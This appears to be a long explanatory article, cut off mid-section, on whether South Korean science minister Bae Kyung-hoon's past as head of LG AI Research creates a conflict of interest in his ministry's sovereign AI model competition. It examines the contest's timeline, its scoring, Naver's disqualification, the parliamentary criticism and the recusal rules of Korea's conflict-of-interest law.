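# The conflict-of-interest criticism of Bae Kyung-hoon over LG's bid in South Korea's sovereign AI model competition

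## Bae Kyung-hoon, LG AI Research and the national model competition

Bae Kyung-hoon is South Korea's minister of science and ICT and a deputy prime minister. Until 30 June 2025 he ran LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's artificial intelligence laboratory. The ministry he now heads runs a publicly funded competition to build national AI models, and LG AI Research is one of the competitors. Critics say Bae's past at LG taints the contest. The ministry replies that outside experts decide it, using criteria the teams agreed to. How much weight the criticism deserves depends a good deal on when Bae left LG, when the ministry wrote the rules, and who was minister when it applied them.

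The competitors are building foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and that developers can use to build many applications. The government wants these models for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. The contest is officially called the Independent AI Foundation Model Project. Korean newspapers shorten the name to *dokpamo*, and a plainer English equivalent is "sovereign model project".

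### Bae's career and appointment

Bae has a doctorate in computer vision and spent nearly two decades in corporate research. His official CV, reproduced by the Austrian science ministry (BMBWF, 2026), starts with a job at the defence electronics firm Samsung Thales in 2006. He moved to the research arm of the mobile operator SK Telecom in 2011 and to LG's economic research institute in 2016. He then worked in AI at two other parts of LG before becoming the founding president of LG AI Research. *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership* (Ahn, 2025) dates that appointment to 2020, while the CV dates it to 2021.

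The laboratory's main product is EXAONE, a family of language models. According to Ahn, LG AI Research under Bae developed the first version in 2021, put it to commercial use in 2023 and released the third version as open source in 2024. EXAONE Deep, a reasoning model, followed in March 2025. LG's entry in the sovereign model project, K-EXAONE, belongs to the same family. Bae led the team that created the product line now under evaluation, so his tie to the entry is closer than that of a former employee from elsewhere in LG.

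According to the CV, Bae also worked until 2016 at SK Telecom, another contestant, and in 2023 became a non-permanent director of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), the state agency that supplies the teams with computing power. The CV dates each post with a single year, so it does not show how long the directorship lasted.

President Lee Jae Myung nominated Bae on 23 June 2025. Eight days earlier, he had appointed Ha Jung-woo, head of the AI Innovation Center at the internet company Naver, to the new post of senior presidential secretary for AI. Naver's cloud arm would soon enter the competition too. Both men had argued for homegrown models before joining the government. Ahn reported that earlier in 2025, while still at LG, Bae warned a National Assembly hearing that going without a sovereign foundation model would be akin to "forfeiting national strategic assets".

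At his confirmation hearing on 14 July, Bae said the country must have its sovereign AI by the following year, according to Financial News' *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon* (2025). Lee appointed him on 17 July, making him the first member of the new cabinet to win confirmation. Oh (2025), in *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention*, wrote that the Assembly had adopted the confirmation report without significant opposition. The worries Oh reported from the scientific community were that a government full of AI specialists might neglect the rest of science, and that someone from the private sector might not grasp how public institutions work.

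The ministry later regained deputy-prime-minister level after 17 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Construction Begins on National AI Computing Center, Infrastructure Expansion Underway*. By August 2026, when the ministry announced the results of the project's second evaluation, Bae was both minister and deputy prime minister.

### The sovereign model project

The ministry published its call for teams on 20 June 2025, three days before Bae's nomination. AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* set out the terms. The ministry would pick up to five teams and narrow them to two through phased evaluations. Each team had to aim for at least 95% of the performance of the best global models released in the preceding six months. The teams also had to involve university students, and their models were to be open source so that companies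 and public bodies could use them.

Fifteen consortia applied by the 21 July deadline. Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research* reported that the ministry reviewed their documents and heard presentations from ten of them. The ministry named five on 4 August. Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging service, was among the applicants not selected.

The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected* describes five quite different plans. LG AI Research proposed a "frontier AI", based on EXAONE, that could do complex tasks at a human-like level. Naver Cloud wanted a single model for text, images, audio and video. SK Telecom brought together makers of chips, models, data and services, and promised to open its models to startups. Upstage, the only startup of the five, planned to design its own architecture and scale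 it from 100 billion to 300 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). NC AI, a spin-off of the game company NCSoft, aimed at industrial uses, and its test cases included robots and drones.

Reports from the programme's first months differ on its funding. Gülen (2025), in *South Korea funds LG Exaone 4.0, SKT A.X for AI sovereignty*, put the programme at 530 billion won, about $390 million. When the ministry chose the five teams, the Asia Business Daily reported that they would receive about 200 billion won in support. The smaller sum may cover only part of the programme, but the two reports have no common breakdown that would confirm this. Gülen also reported that the teams are reviewed every six months, with the weakest dropping out and the rest keeping their funding, until two remain.

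### What a place is worth

Most of the support comes as computing power. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) running together for months, and the newest GPUs are expensive and hard to get. The June 2025 call offered each team 500 GPUs at first, and possibly more than 1,000 for teams that did well. For the third stage, which began after the second evaluation, the ministry promised about 1,000 per team. These are Nvidia B200 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026).

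At a briefing on 18 August 2026, ministry official Choi Dong-won estimated that renting the chips for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, or some 120 billion won for the three remaining teams, according to a transcript in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). That is roughly $30 million per team and about 40 million won per chip. The teams receive the use of the machines, not cash.

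Besides computing, a team could get up to 10 billion won a year under the original terms for joint data purchases, 3 to 5 billion won for building and refining data, and up to 2 billion won a year in matching funds to recruit researchers from abroad. This support totals at most 17 billion won a year, less than half the value of six months of third-stage computing.

LG AI Research had a particular need for chips. On 22 July 2025, a day after applications closed, its co-head Lee Hong-lak said that of the things good AI requires, "LG has everything except infrastructure", which the government was now stepping in to build (Jo, 2025, *LG aims for global AI elite with next-gen Exaone platform*). Lee was talking about government policy in general, but the project was the most direct way for a laboratory like LG's to benefit from it.

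The companies' reputations are also at stake. The Korean press calls the eventual winners "national representative AI", in the language of Olympic teams. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) cites an industry official who said people had worried from the beginning that the eliminated companies would look technologically weak. A place in the final two could also lead to more money. The government plans a separate 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier models, the most capable class, from March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government is considering incentives for finalists that join.

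### Who set the rules, and when

The competition's opening rules predate Bae's time in office. When the project launched on 20 June 2025, Bae was still president of LG AI Research. The minister was Yoo Sang-im, who is named in ministry notices from that spring such as the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Announcement of New Basic Research Projects* (2025). Song Sang-hoon, the ministry's head of information and communications policy, spoke for the project at its launch. The limit of five teams, the cut to two, the 95% target and the growing allotment of chips all date from that call. Bae has dated the evaluation method even earlier. In a speech on 27 August 2026, he asked whether a method drawn up "a year and a half ago" still suited the field, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*. Taken literally, that means early 2025, though the phrase was probably a round figure.

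The ministry applied those rules during Bae's tenure. He took office four days before applications closed. The ministry named the five teams eighteen days after his appointment, with Song again making the announcement, and has since published the results of two evaluations.

The ministry also changed the rules for the second evaluation. It raised the maximum score that expert reviewers could give for usefulness from 10 points to 15, and reserved another 25 of the 100 points for people who tried out the models. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said that the changes served the project's purpose and that the ministry had agreed on them with the companies and published them beforehand. Kim expects the third stage to have a "moving target", a standard that the ministry will work out with the remaining teams as the technology changes.

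The dates show that Bae cannot have designed the original contest as minister. They support the narrower claim that a former head of LG AI Research has led the ministry during every selection and at least one change in the scoring, but they do not show whether Bae personally chose the teams or set the points.

### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

An official has a conflict of interest when their private ties could influence, or could reasonably seem to influence, an official decision. Writers on public ethics usually distinguish three kinds, and much of the dispute over Bae is hard to follow without this distinction.

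An *actual* conflict exists when an official is handling a decision that affects their own private interest. Suppose a minister owns shares in a construction company and must approve the winner of a contract the company has bid for. The minister has a conflict even if they choose the best bid.

A conflict is *potential* when an official has an interest that their duties do not yet involve. For example, the same minister owns the same shares, but the company has not bid for anything. If it does bid, the conflict becomes actual unless the minister sells the shares or leaves the decision to someone else.

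An *apparent* conflict depends on how things look to a reasonable outsider. If a minister sold all his shares in a company a year ago, people who know he held them may still suspect favouritism when the company wins. Even a mistaken suspicion can do damage, because the losing bidders and the public need to trust the result.

None of the three is misconduct. To show misconduct, a critic would need evidence that the official used the post to favour the private interest. A conflict of interest is only a motive to do so, or the appearance of one.

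Former employment is hard to classify in this scheme. Leaving a job ends the salary, but a person may keep shares or deferred pay, hope to return, or feel loyal to old colleagues and a product they made together. A critic alleging an actual conflict would have to show that Bae still had some such interest after June 2025 and that he himself makes decisions affecting LG's place in the contest. The charge of an apparent conflict can rest on only two public facts, that Bae founded the laboratory and that he heads the ministry running the contest.

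The organisers themselves checked for conflicts of interest at a much lower level, among members of the public whom the ministry recruited to rate the models in the second evaluation. About 1,400 people applied. The ministry drew 200 at random, checked where each of them worked and took pledges about conflicts of interest, according to the briefing that 안 transcribed. Some had a conflict and others never submitted their answers, which left 185 raters. Their combined verdict counted for 10 points out of 100. The check covered only current employers, so it would not have picked up a tie like Bae's, which is to a former employer.

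### The stages of the contest

- **20 June 2025:** the ministry opens the call for teams.
- **21 July 2025:** applications close, with 15 consortia in the running.
- **4 August 2025:** the ministry names LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.
- **30 December 2025:** the project holds a public presentation in Seoul, at which Bae speaks.
- **15 January 2026:** the ministry announces the first-stage results. Naver Cloud and NC AI leave the contest, and a startup, Motif Technologies, later joins through an additional call.
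- **18 August 2026:** the ministry announces the second-stage results. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage go on to the third stage.
- **February 2027:** the ministry expects to select the two finalists. On 1 October 2026 Edaily's *독자 AI파운데이션 모델 3차, 탈락 없을 수도…3개 모두 지원 검토* (2026) reported that officials were considering support for all three remaining teams instead, but later that month the ministry confirmed the plan for two.

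## The case that Bae's LG past taints the competition

### The overlap in June 2025

The first complaint about Bae and LG concerned the seven days between his nomination as minister and his departure from the company. The ministry had already opened its call for teams, and Bae was still running an LG laboratory that would soon apply for the ministry's support.

Bae answered the criticism at his confirmation hearing on 14 July. Financial News reported him as saying that he had asked the company to accept his resignation, that LG had processed his departure as of 30 June, and that he had received his severance pay. His account is consistent with his employment having ended fully two weeks before the hearing. In the answer as reported, though, he did not say when he had made the request, or whether he still held LG shares or was owed deferred pay. LG's application was due three weeks after he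 left, so its staff may well have started on the bid while he was in charge. Overseeing that work would have been normal for the head of a laboratory, but it could tie him to the bid as well as to the company.

Lawmakers do not seem to have pressed Bae about LG's bid at his confirmation hearing. Asia Business Daily's *Confirmation Hearing Ends After 9 Hours* describes questions on research budgets, the AI Basic Act, copyright in training data, mobile phone charges and Google's request to export detailed maps, but none about the bid. Members of the opposition People Power Party had delayed the morning session with a protest about broadcasting laws. Someone may have raised the bid without it being reported, since an article can include only a small part of a nine-hour hearing. Still, applications were due to close a week later, so this was the obvious time for the opposition to demand that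 Bae stay out of the competition.

### LG's win and Naver's disqualification

The charge of favouritism took shape after the first evaluation. On 15 January 2026, almost exactly six months after Bae took office, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung announced that LG AI Research had come first. *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (Kim, 2026) reported that LG scored 33.6 out of 40 on benchmark tests, 31.6 out of 35 from expert reviewers and all 25 points from users, which makes 90.2 out of 100. Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* reported that LG led in every category.

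The ministry did not publish the other teams' scores, saying that this could harm the companies. Outsiders therefore knew that LG had won but not by how much.

The ministry had planned to keep four of the five teams but kept three. It eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored in the top four, but the ministry disqualified it after ruling that its model did not count as an independent foundation model.

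The ruling was based on the encoders in Naver's entry. Naver had designed the model to handle images, audio and video as well as text, so it needed encoders to turn pictures and sounds into numbers that the rest of the model could process. What an encoder does depends on its weights, the values it acquires in training. Naver wrote in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model unchanged. According to Bizhankook, that model was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

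At the briefing, which Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) published in translation, the ministry said that a team had to start from blank weights and train them itself. It accepted that developers commonly use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had left the borrowed weights frozen, without training them further. Ryu likened this to "free-riding" on someone else's training. The ministry said that many of the expert reviewers had raised the same limitation.

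Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part made up only a small share of the model. The ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation ended. The ministry also said Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand.

Critics called the independence rule vague, with some justification. Kim reports that the guidelines required models designed and pre-trained in South Korea and excluded those that a team had merely fine-tuned from a foreign base model. This leaves unclear how much borrowed material a model may contain if its makers trained the rest themselves. The ministry partly conceded this at the same briefing by promising more specific standards, with scores based on how much of the training a team had done itself, "so there is no confusion" in later rounds.

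A vague rule is not necessarily biased, though. The ministry said it had checked the other four teams' technical reports and found that each team had designed its own model and trained the weights itself. Reviewers also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom, which were also rivals of LG, for how they had credited earlier work. The ministry treated this as an ethical lapse and let both advance.

LG also did not need Naver's disqualification to advance, because it already ranked first. The disqualification did benefit LG by removing a strong competitor for the final two places. But it also benefited SK Telecom and Upstage, arguably more, because lower-ranked teams have more to fear from a strong rival.

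### The extra call

Two teams had left instead of the planned one, so the ministry announced that it would recruit a replacement. Kim described this as a rematch between Naver Cloud and NC AI, but the briefing transcript shows that the call was also open to the consortia that had failed to get in the previous summer and to any company able to form a new one. The newcomer would get the same total time and computing support as the others, and the ministry was willing to delay the second evaluation by about a month to make up for the late start. First-round results would not count against a returning company.

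The ministry had not planned this, saying that "a situation arose that we did not anticipate". A reporter at the briefing recalled that it had earlier promised eliminated teams support for specialised models, not another try at the main contest. Asked whether the change would cause a row about favouritism, the ministry said it was "absolutely not about favoring any particular company" and that it wanted as many companies as possible to have access to GPUs. It added that if nobody suitable applied, it might give the spare resources to the three remaining teams.

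The reporter asked about favours to the companies that had lost. The extra call is weak evidence that officials favoured LG, and may even be evidence against it. Officials who wanted to help LG could have gone straight to the fallback, which would have given LG more chips and one fewer competitor. Instead they gave Naver a chance to return, though Naver said it was not considering it. The place went to Motif Technologies, a startup that later beat LG on an international benchmark but was eliminated in August.

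### The charge in *Alpha Biz*

Four days after the results, Kim (2026) wrote in *South Korea’s ‘National Champion AI’ Project Mired in Controversy*, an article for the business outlet *Alpha Biz*, that Bae's background had fuelled allegations of favouritism. LG, his former employer, had been expected to win from the start, and Naver's surprise exit had led to speculation that the outcome "may have been predetermined". Kim called the independence criterion poorly defined and noted that the original announcement had not provided for a second chance. Kim also reported talk of "reverse discrimination" against Naver, which had done much to build the country's AI industry.

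*Alpha Biz* attributed all this to unnamed market observers, industry participants and critics. It reported no instruction from Bae, no meeting and no altered score. One of its subheadings mentions "collusion allegations", but the text beneath describes no agreement. Even the remark that people had expected LG to win is ambiguous, since they might have expected it because LG had a good model.

The same article blamed Ha Jung-woo, the presidential AI secretary recruited from Naver, for not ensuring that policy reflected technical realities. Naver lost the competition despite Ha's position, which weakens the inference that the government favours officials' former employers. Naver's loss does not clear Bae, however, because his ministry ran the contest, while Ha worked in the president's office.

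Kim (2026) reported in *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* that in August 2026, after the second evaluation, experts asked why the expert reviewers had given LG the highest marks when it came last of the four teams on the international benchmark. One said that LG had enlarged its model without doing the later fine-tuning properly, and questioned what was innovative about that. Another suspected that the organisers, in trying to avoid conflicts of interest, had excluded the people who knew most about building such models. The experts wanted the ministry to publish each team's detailed scores and the reasons for them. Their case was more specific than that of the critics in *Alpha Biz*, but they too were anonymous, and the article did not mention Bae.

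### The parliamentary audits of October 2026

On 6 October, during the National Assembly's annual questioning of ministries, the opposition criticized both the direction of the project and the fairness of its evaluation, according to Edaily's *野 "독파모 표류" vs 배경훈 "AI 3위 성과, 사업 계속* (2026). Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party told Bae that the project had achieved far too little for all the publicity. Park said some people were calling it an "AI Daejang-dong", after a property scandal in which a few private investors made enormous profits from a public-private development. 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다*, report that Bae replied that the second evaluation had strengthened the country's position as third in the world in AI, and that many startups were taking part alongside the large companies.

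The most detailed criticism came from Kim Jang-gyeom, another People Power Party lawmaker. On 6 October he said that about 67% of the AI specialists who tested the models as users had taken part in both evaluations. On 15 October he said that five of the eight expert judges who chose the replacement team in February had also judged earlier rounds. Three of those five had sat on the panel in January, when Naver and NC AI were eliminated. He asked whether it was not reasonable to doubt the fairness of a process in which the same experts removed teams and then picked a substitute. *독파모 평가위원 중복 논란 재점화…국감서 심사 공정성 도마* (김, 2026) reports the exchange, and *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026) gives the same numbers for the judges, from material submitted to the Assembly.

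Kim Jang-gyeom also challenged the explanation that qualified judges are scarce. NIPA, the agency that supplies the teams' computing power, had 7,521 registered evaluators, and 57% of them had judged nothing in five years. The busiest 320 had done 38% of the judging. NIPA's president, Park Yun-kyu, said the agency normally draws candidates at random and then asks who is available. He had been told that no expert judge served in both the first and the second evaluation. He and Eom Yeol, by then the ministry's head of AI policy, both promised to look into the February panel.

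It is fair to object to using the same judges repeatedly, because any bias they have carries over from one round to the next. But the objection is only loosely connected to LG. LG was not a candidate in February, and the panel chose a team that later outscored LG on the international benchmark, which would be an odd choice if the judges wanted to protect LG.

None of these reports quotes a lawmaker who mentions Bae's years at LG. On 6 October, Cho Kyung-tae of the People Power Party did ask Bae about LG Uplus, the group's mobile carrier. The company had reinstalled the operating system on servers after a state agency warned it of a possible breach, and it was suspected of a cover-up. Bae answered that if investigators established deliberate destruction of evidence, the ministry should "of course" ask LG Uplus to let customers leave without a penalty, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026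 국감] 독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"⋯해킹 사태에는 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"(종합)*. That would cost an LG company money, but a conditional promise made in public is little evidence of how he would treat the laboratory he founded.

### Intervention, unprompted favour and appearance

Critics often conflate three accusations that need quite different evidence. The most serious is that Bae himself intervened to help LG. As evidence, they cite his career, the timing and LG's win. Those facts are also consistent with LG simply having built the best model, and neither *Alpha Biz* nor the lawmakers in October produced a document or witness showing that Bae had influenced the result.

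A subtler accusation is that officials or judges favoured LG without being told to. They all knew who the minister was and which model his old team had made. Critics have more support for this accusation because the ministry left itself a lot of discretion: it interpreted a loose independence rule after seeing the entries, added an unplanned call, and published too few scores for outsiders to check the margins. Each of these left room for bias. To show actual bias, critics would need to identify a decision in which officials treated LG more leniently than a rival in the same position, and they have not done so. In Naver's case, the ministry could also cite a fact in the company's own technical report.

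The third accusation is that the appearance of a conflict of interest does harm even if everyone behaved properly. Critics also told *Alpha Biz* that it was already an administrative failure for a national project to be entangled in suspicions about officials' affiliations. This is the critics' strongest argument, because nobody disputes the facts behind it. However, they have not shown how much harm followed. Naver declined to come back, for example, but *Bizhankook* does not report that Bae's past was the reason.

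Bae has himself treated the appearance of favouritism as a reason to change a policy. On 23 October, Park Jeong-ha warned that the government's planned frontier AI programme, funded by about 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private investment, could hand a monopoly to a favoured group. Bae replied that the ministry had first considered giving the work to the two eventual winners of the sovereign model project. But the programme would supply more than 10,000 GPUs, compared with about 1,000 per team in the existing contest, and he said the ministry had expected controversy over giving so much support to particular companies. It decided to hold a separate open call and to invest in the project instead of giving a grant, as 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* reported. Bae was talking about companies in general and did not mention LG, one of the three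 teams still competing for those two places.

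## Recusal, outside judges and the replies of Bae and his ministry

### What the law requires of a minister

South Korea's general law on officials' conflicts of interest, the Act on the Prevention of Conflict of Interest Related to Duties of Public Servants, has been in force since May 2022. Under it, a conflict exists when an official's private interests impair, or might impair, the fair performance of a duty.

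Any corporation or organisation where an official worked during the two years before taking office counts as a private interest. In its 2021 guide, the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which administers the Act, gives the example of a lawyer who joins a government appeals division and then encounters a case argued by the law firm he left eighteen months earlier. Bae left LG 17 days before he became minister and SK Telecom in 2016, so the rule covers LG AI Research but not SK Telecom.

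The two years run backwards from the appointment, and the Act as passed in 2021 sets no date when the tie expires. Read literally, this means LG AI Research remains a private interest for as long as Bae is minister. On a more lenient reading, the tie would expire two years after he left the company, at the end of June 2027, which is still four months after the ministry expects to choose the finalists.

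Under the Act, an official has duties concerning a former employer only if the official's work affects it directly. The Act lists 16 kinds of work, including managing subsidies and other public funds and carrying out evaluations for public bodies. The sovereign model project appears to involve both, and LG gains or loses GPUs depending on the result. The Act exempts laws and presidential decrees that apply to the general public, so it would not have kept Bae out of AI legislation.

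When these conditions hold, the official has 14 days from learning of the tie to report it in writing and apply for recusal. In Bae's case the period would have started no later than 4 August 2025, when his ministry named LG as one of the five teams, and ended by 18 August. Most officials report to the head of their agency, but a minister is the head, so he reports to the ministry's conflict of interest officer, who decides what to do without him. To address the concern that a subordinate will not stand up to a minister, the commission's guide states that the officer must notify a court or investigators of any breach by the head.

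The commission's advice suggests that a minister can be doing the listed work even if he does not score entries, though this is arguable. Under that advice, a senior official who neither handles a matter nor receives reports on it has no duty while he is unaware of the tie. Once he learns of the tie, by whatever route, he must report it if the matter is within his authority. The commission applies the same reasoning to a regional police chief whose son is under investigation by the chief's own force. The chief must report this and stay out of the case, but can still direct all the others. By analogy, Bae could have recused himself from the contest and still run the rest of the ministry.

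An official who applies for recusal is not always recused. The officer can suspend the official from the task, name a deputy or reassign the work. The officer can also let the official carry on, with a colleague checking that he acts fairly, if he is extremely hard to replace or if the public interest in his doing the work is greater. The Act lists national security and economic development as examples of that interest, so a national AI programme could plausibly qualify. The commission pointed to this exception when it explained why the law would not leave ministries without leadership. The Act also accepts compliance with another set of rules that has its own recusal procedure. Bae could therefore have reported his tie to LG and lawfully continued to oversee the contest.

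Ministers must also file a list of the private-sector work they did in the three years before taking office, including the employers and what the work involved. The list is due within 30 days of taking office, which for Bae meant by 16 August 2025. The ministry may publish the list but does not have to. An official can be fined up to 20 million won (about $15,000) for failing to report a private interest and up to 10 million won for failing to file the work history. Either failure can also lead to disciplinary action.

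### What Bae did about the tie

A search of web and news coverage found no record that Bae reported LG as a private interest or recused himself from any part of the project. This is weak evidence that he did neither, because the Act does not require anyone to publish these reports and forbids the officials who process them from revealing secrets they learn in doing so. Bae could have filed a report without the public knowing, but the public cannot assume that he complied.

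Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* reported that concerns about a conflict of interest had come up before he took office. However, a nominee's statements to journalists could not replace the written report, because the duty to file it begins only once the official is in office.

Bae did not announce the evaluation results himself, but this does not establish that he recused himself. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung presented the first evaluation in January, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), and the second in August, according to The Asia Business Daily. A minister who had withdrawn would probably leave the announcements to a deputy, but so would a minister who was still involved and whose deputy ran the programme from day to day.

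Bae spoke publicly in support of the contest. In January 2026, critics alleged that Upstage and Naver had used core technology from China. Asia Business Daily's *Paik Kyung-hoon and Ha Jungwoo Call for "Strict and Transparent Review"*, which spells Bae's name "Paik", reported that he and Ha Jung-woo wanted a rigorous review and that Bae promised an objective and fair evaluation. After Naver's elimination, he wrote on Facebook that "as the minister in charge" he took the concerns about the eliminated companies and the extra call seriously. Digital Today reported that in the same post he explained why the ministry had departed from its plan to drop one team, and insisted on upholding the standard of technological sovereignty.

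A minister would normally defend a ruling by his ministry, even one that removed a rival of LG. But the post shows that any recusal by Bae did not stop him from explaining and defending the results. It might still have covered the choice of reviewers, the scoring or decisions about LG.

Bae could have applied for recusal whether or not the law required it. Asia Business Daily's *The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission Establishes Guidelines to Prevent Self-Investigation* reports that officials with no duty to seek recusal may still do so if a personal relationship raises concerns about fairness.

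A summary of the Act hosted by the Korea Research Institute for Local Administration puts the shareholding threshold at 30% of a company's shares, counting the official's and family's holdings together. An executive's ordinary stake in a conglomerate would fall far short of that, so under this Act Bae's old job matters more than any LG shares he may have kept. Shares would still give him a financial motive, which the job alone no longer does. Ministers declare their assets under a separate law, the Public Service Ethics Act, and those declarations are the natural place to check whether he owned LG shares and sold them.

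### How the evaluation limits favouritism

The ministry has mostly defended the procedure rather than Bae. It gave its fullest reply on 27 August 2026, nine days after Motif's elimination, and Kim (2026) reported it in detail in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*.

The ministry said it had consulted the four teams on the criteria several times before the second evaluation, then announced the final plan, and that no team had objected. Setting the criteria in advance makes it hard for officials to invent a rule after seeing which model it would help. The consultation also gave LG's rivals a chance to spot a criterion that suited LG. Their silence is some evidence that they thought the plan was fair, though not strong evidence, since they depended on the ministry for their GPUs and may have preferred not to challenge it. The ministry also remained in charge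 of drafting the plan.

The ministry revises the goals and criteria every six months, which gives it a new opportunity to influence the contest at each stage. It has good technical reasons to do so, since a target from early 2025 would be far too easy for a model in late 2026. In January, according to Inven Global, officials said they would keep the broad structure of benchmarks, experts and users, while allowing for new trends such as physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The changes they then made for the second evaluation, including a new international benchmark, are defensible, but involved choices that could help one team more than another, even if every team knew about them in advance.

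The next safeguard is that outsiders do the expert marking. In the second evaluation, ten people from industry, universities and research institutes questioned the teams and read their documents. Neither Bae nor his officials had a vote. If NIPA draws candidates at random, as it says it normally does, an official would struggle to pack a panel with people friendly to LG. The protection is weaker when the same people judge repeatedly, as Kim Jang-gyeom complained in October.

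The Act also extends the duty to report private interests to outsiders who carry out official evaluations under the law. A reviewer who had recently worked for LG, or was advising it, would have to disclose the tie and apply to withdraw. The report would formally go to the head of the body receiving the evaluation, who is Bae if that body is the ministry, although the conflict of interest officer would process it. These rules address ties between reviewers and teams, but they do much less about a reviewer with no connection to LG who hopes for future research money from the ministry and guesses that the minister would like LG to do well. No one has shown that any reviewer thought this way, but a check on employment would not detect it.

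Kim reported that in August people in the industry asked who the judges were and what criteria they had used. There is a reasonable case for keeping reviewers anonymous during an evaluation, when companies might lobby them. The case is weaker afterwards, because outsiders need the names to check for any ties the organisers missed.

The ministry also spread the scoring across several groups. It excluded the highest and lowest expert marks before taking an average, which limits the effect of one biased reviewer. A foreign company, Artificial Analysis, supplied part of the benchmark score, and specialists and members of the public tried the models. Someone would have had to influence several largely unconnected groups to rig the overall result. But the ministry still decided how many points each group could award, and changing those weights can alter the result even if everyone marks honestly.

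Finally, eliminated teams could object within ten days of the first evaluation. The ministry said it would open the extra call only once that period had ended and the results were final. An objection gives a team a chance to correct a mistake about its own model, but it is less useful for showing that the judges treated LG more generously. To show that, a losing team would need LG's detailed marks and its own, with the reasons for both. In January the ministry withheld the other teams' scores. It published the breakdown of the second evaluation only after Motif had asked for it and the other teams had agreed.

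The conflict of interest law also lets a party with a direct interest in a decision ask an agency to exclude an official whose private ties might make the decision unfair. In principle, a competitor could therefore have challenged Bae's role without proving that LG's score was wrong.

These safeguards make it difficult for a minister to change LG's marks, but he could still influence other decisions about the competition, such as how many teams survive, when a stage ends and whether the ministry admits another team. The ministry made several such decisions after the first evaluation, when it kept three teams and opened the extra call. At the January briefing, a reporter asked why the ministry had brought the choice of two finalists forward to the end of the year. The ministry answered that this followed from eliminating teams in stages, but it later moved the choice to February 2027.

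None of those decisions clearly favoured LG, but recusal is meant to prevent this kind of influence, and outside judges are not a substitute for recusal.

### Bae on favouritism and the frontier AI programme

Bae's most direct comments on favouritism came in October 2026, when lawmakers questioned him about the separate frontier AI programme. On 6 October, Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided to spend trillions of won on it and whether Bae had settled it with a few people inside the ministry. Bae said he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의* reported that he described the plan as still at the ideas stage and said officials had not yet written up the minutes of some meetings. He also told lawmakers at the audit that AI had advanced faster than the government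 expected and that the country needed stronger models for problems such as cybersecurity, according to 서 and 안.

이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*, reported that frontier AI took up both the morning and the afternoon of the audit on 23 October. At that audit, Bae said that an open call had replaced the plan to give the work to the contest's two winners. As 서 reported them, neither Park's question nor Bae's answer was specifically about LG.

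Still, the decision is the best evidence that Bae takes the problem seriously. Under an open call, LG must compete again to get the work, and companies that have left the contest can apply. However, finalists may have an edge if the government adopts the incentives it has considered for them.

Park also complained that the ministry had not produced even the document that first proposed the programme. Bae replied that officials had kept minutes of only some discussions, and that the ministry had handed over everything it had formally recorded. He said lawmakers could inspect the draft budget, although the budget authorities opposed releasing it because they had never given one to the Assembly before. He also denied that the president had ordered the programme, and said the government had not decided whether to set up a special-purpose company to run it.

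The missing minutes concern the frontier programme, not the evaluations that LG passed. They will matter more if LG bids for the programme's funding, because Bae has said he proposed the programme himself. The switch from grants to investment would not exempt it from the conflict of interest law, which covers officials who manage either.

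## What the evaluation scores show about favour to LG

The second evaluation is the best one to check for favour to LG, because it is the only one for which the ministry has published every team's score. Four teams entered new models: LG AI Research with K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom with A.X K2, Upstage with Solar Open2 and Motif Technologies with Motif 3. The ministry planned to drop one team.

### How the scoring worked

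A team could earn up to 100 points. Benchmarks accounted for 40 of these, with 25 from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII) and 15 from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body separate from NIPA. The AAII combines nine tests of skills such as office work, coding and scientific reasoning. The NIA test also covers Korean, safety and following instructions, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

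Ten outside reviewers awarded up to 35 points: 10 for strategy and technology, 10 for achievements and plans, and 15 for the model's wider impact. For each team, the organisers dropped the highest and lowest marks and averaged the other eight. The last 25 points came from people who tried the models and rated each from 1 to 5. Of these, 15 came from 49 "AI experts", who ran AI startups, and 10 from 185 members of the public.

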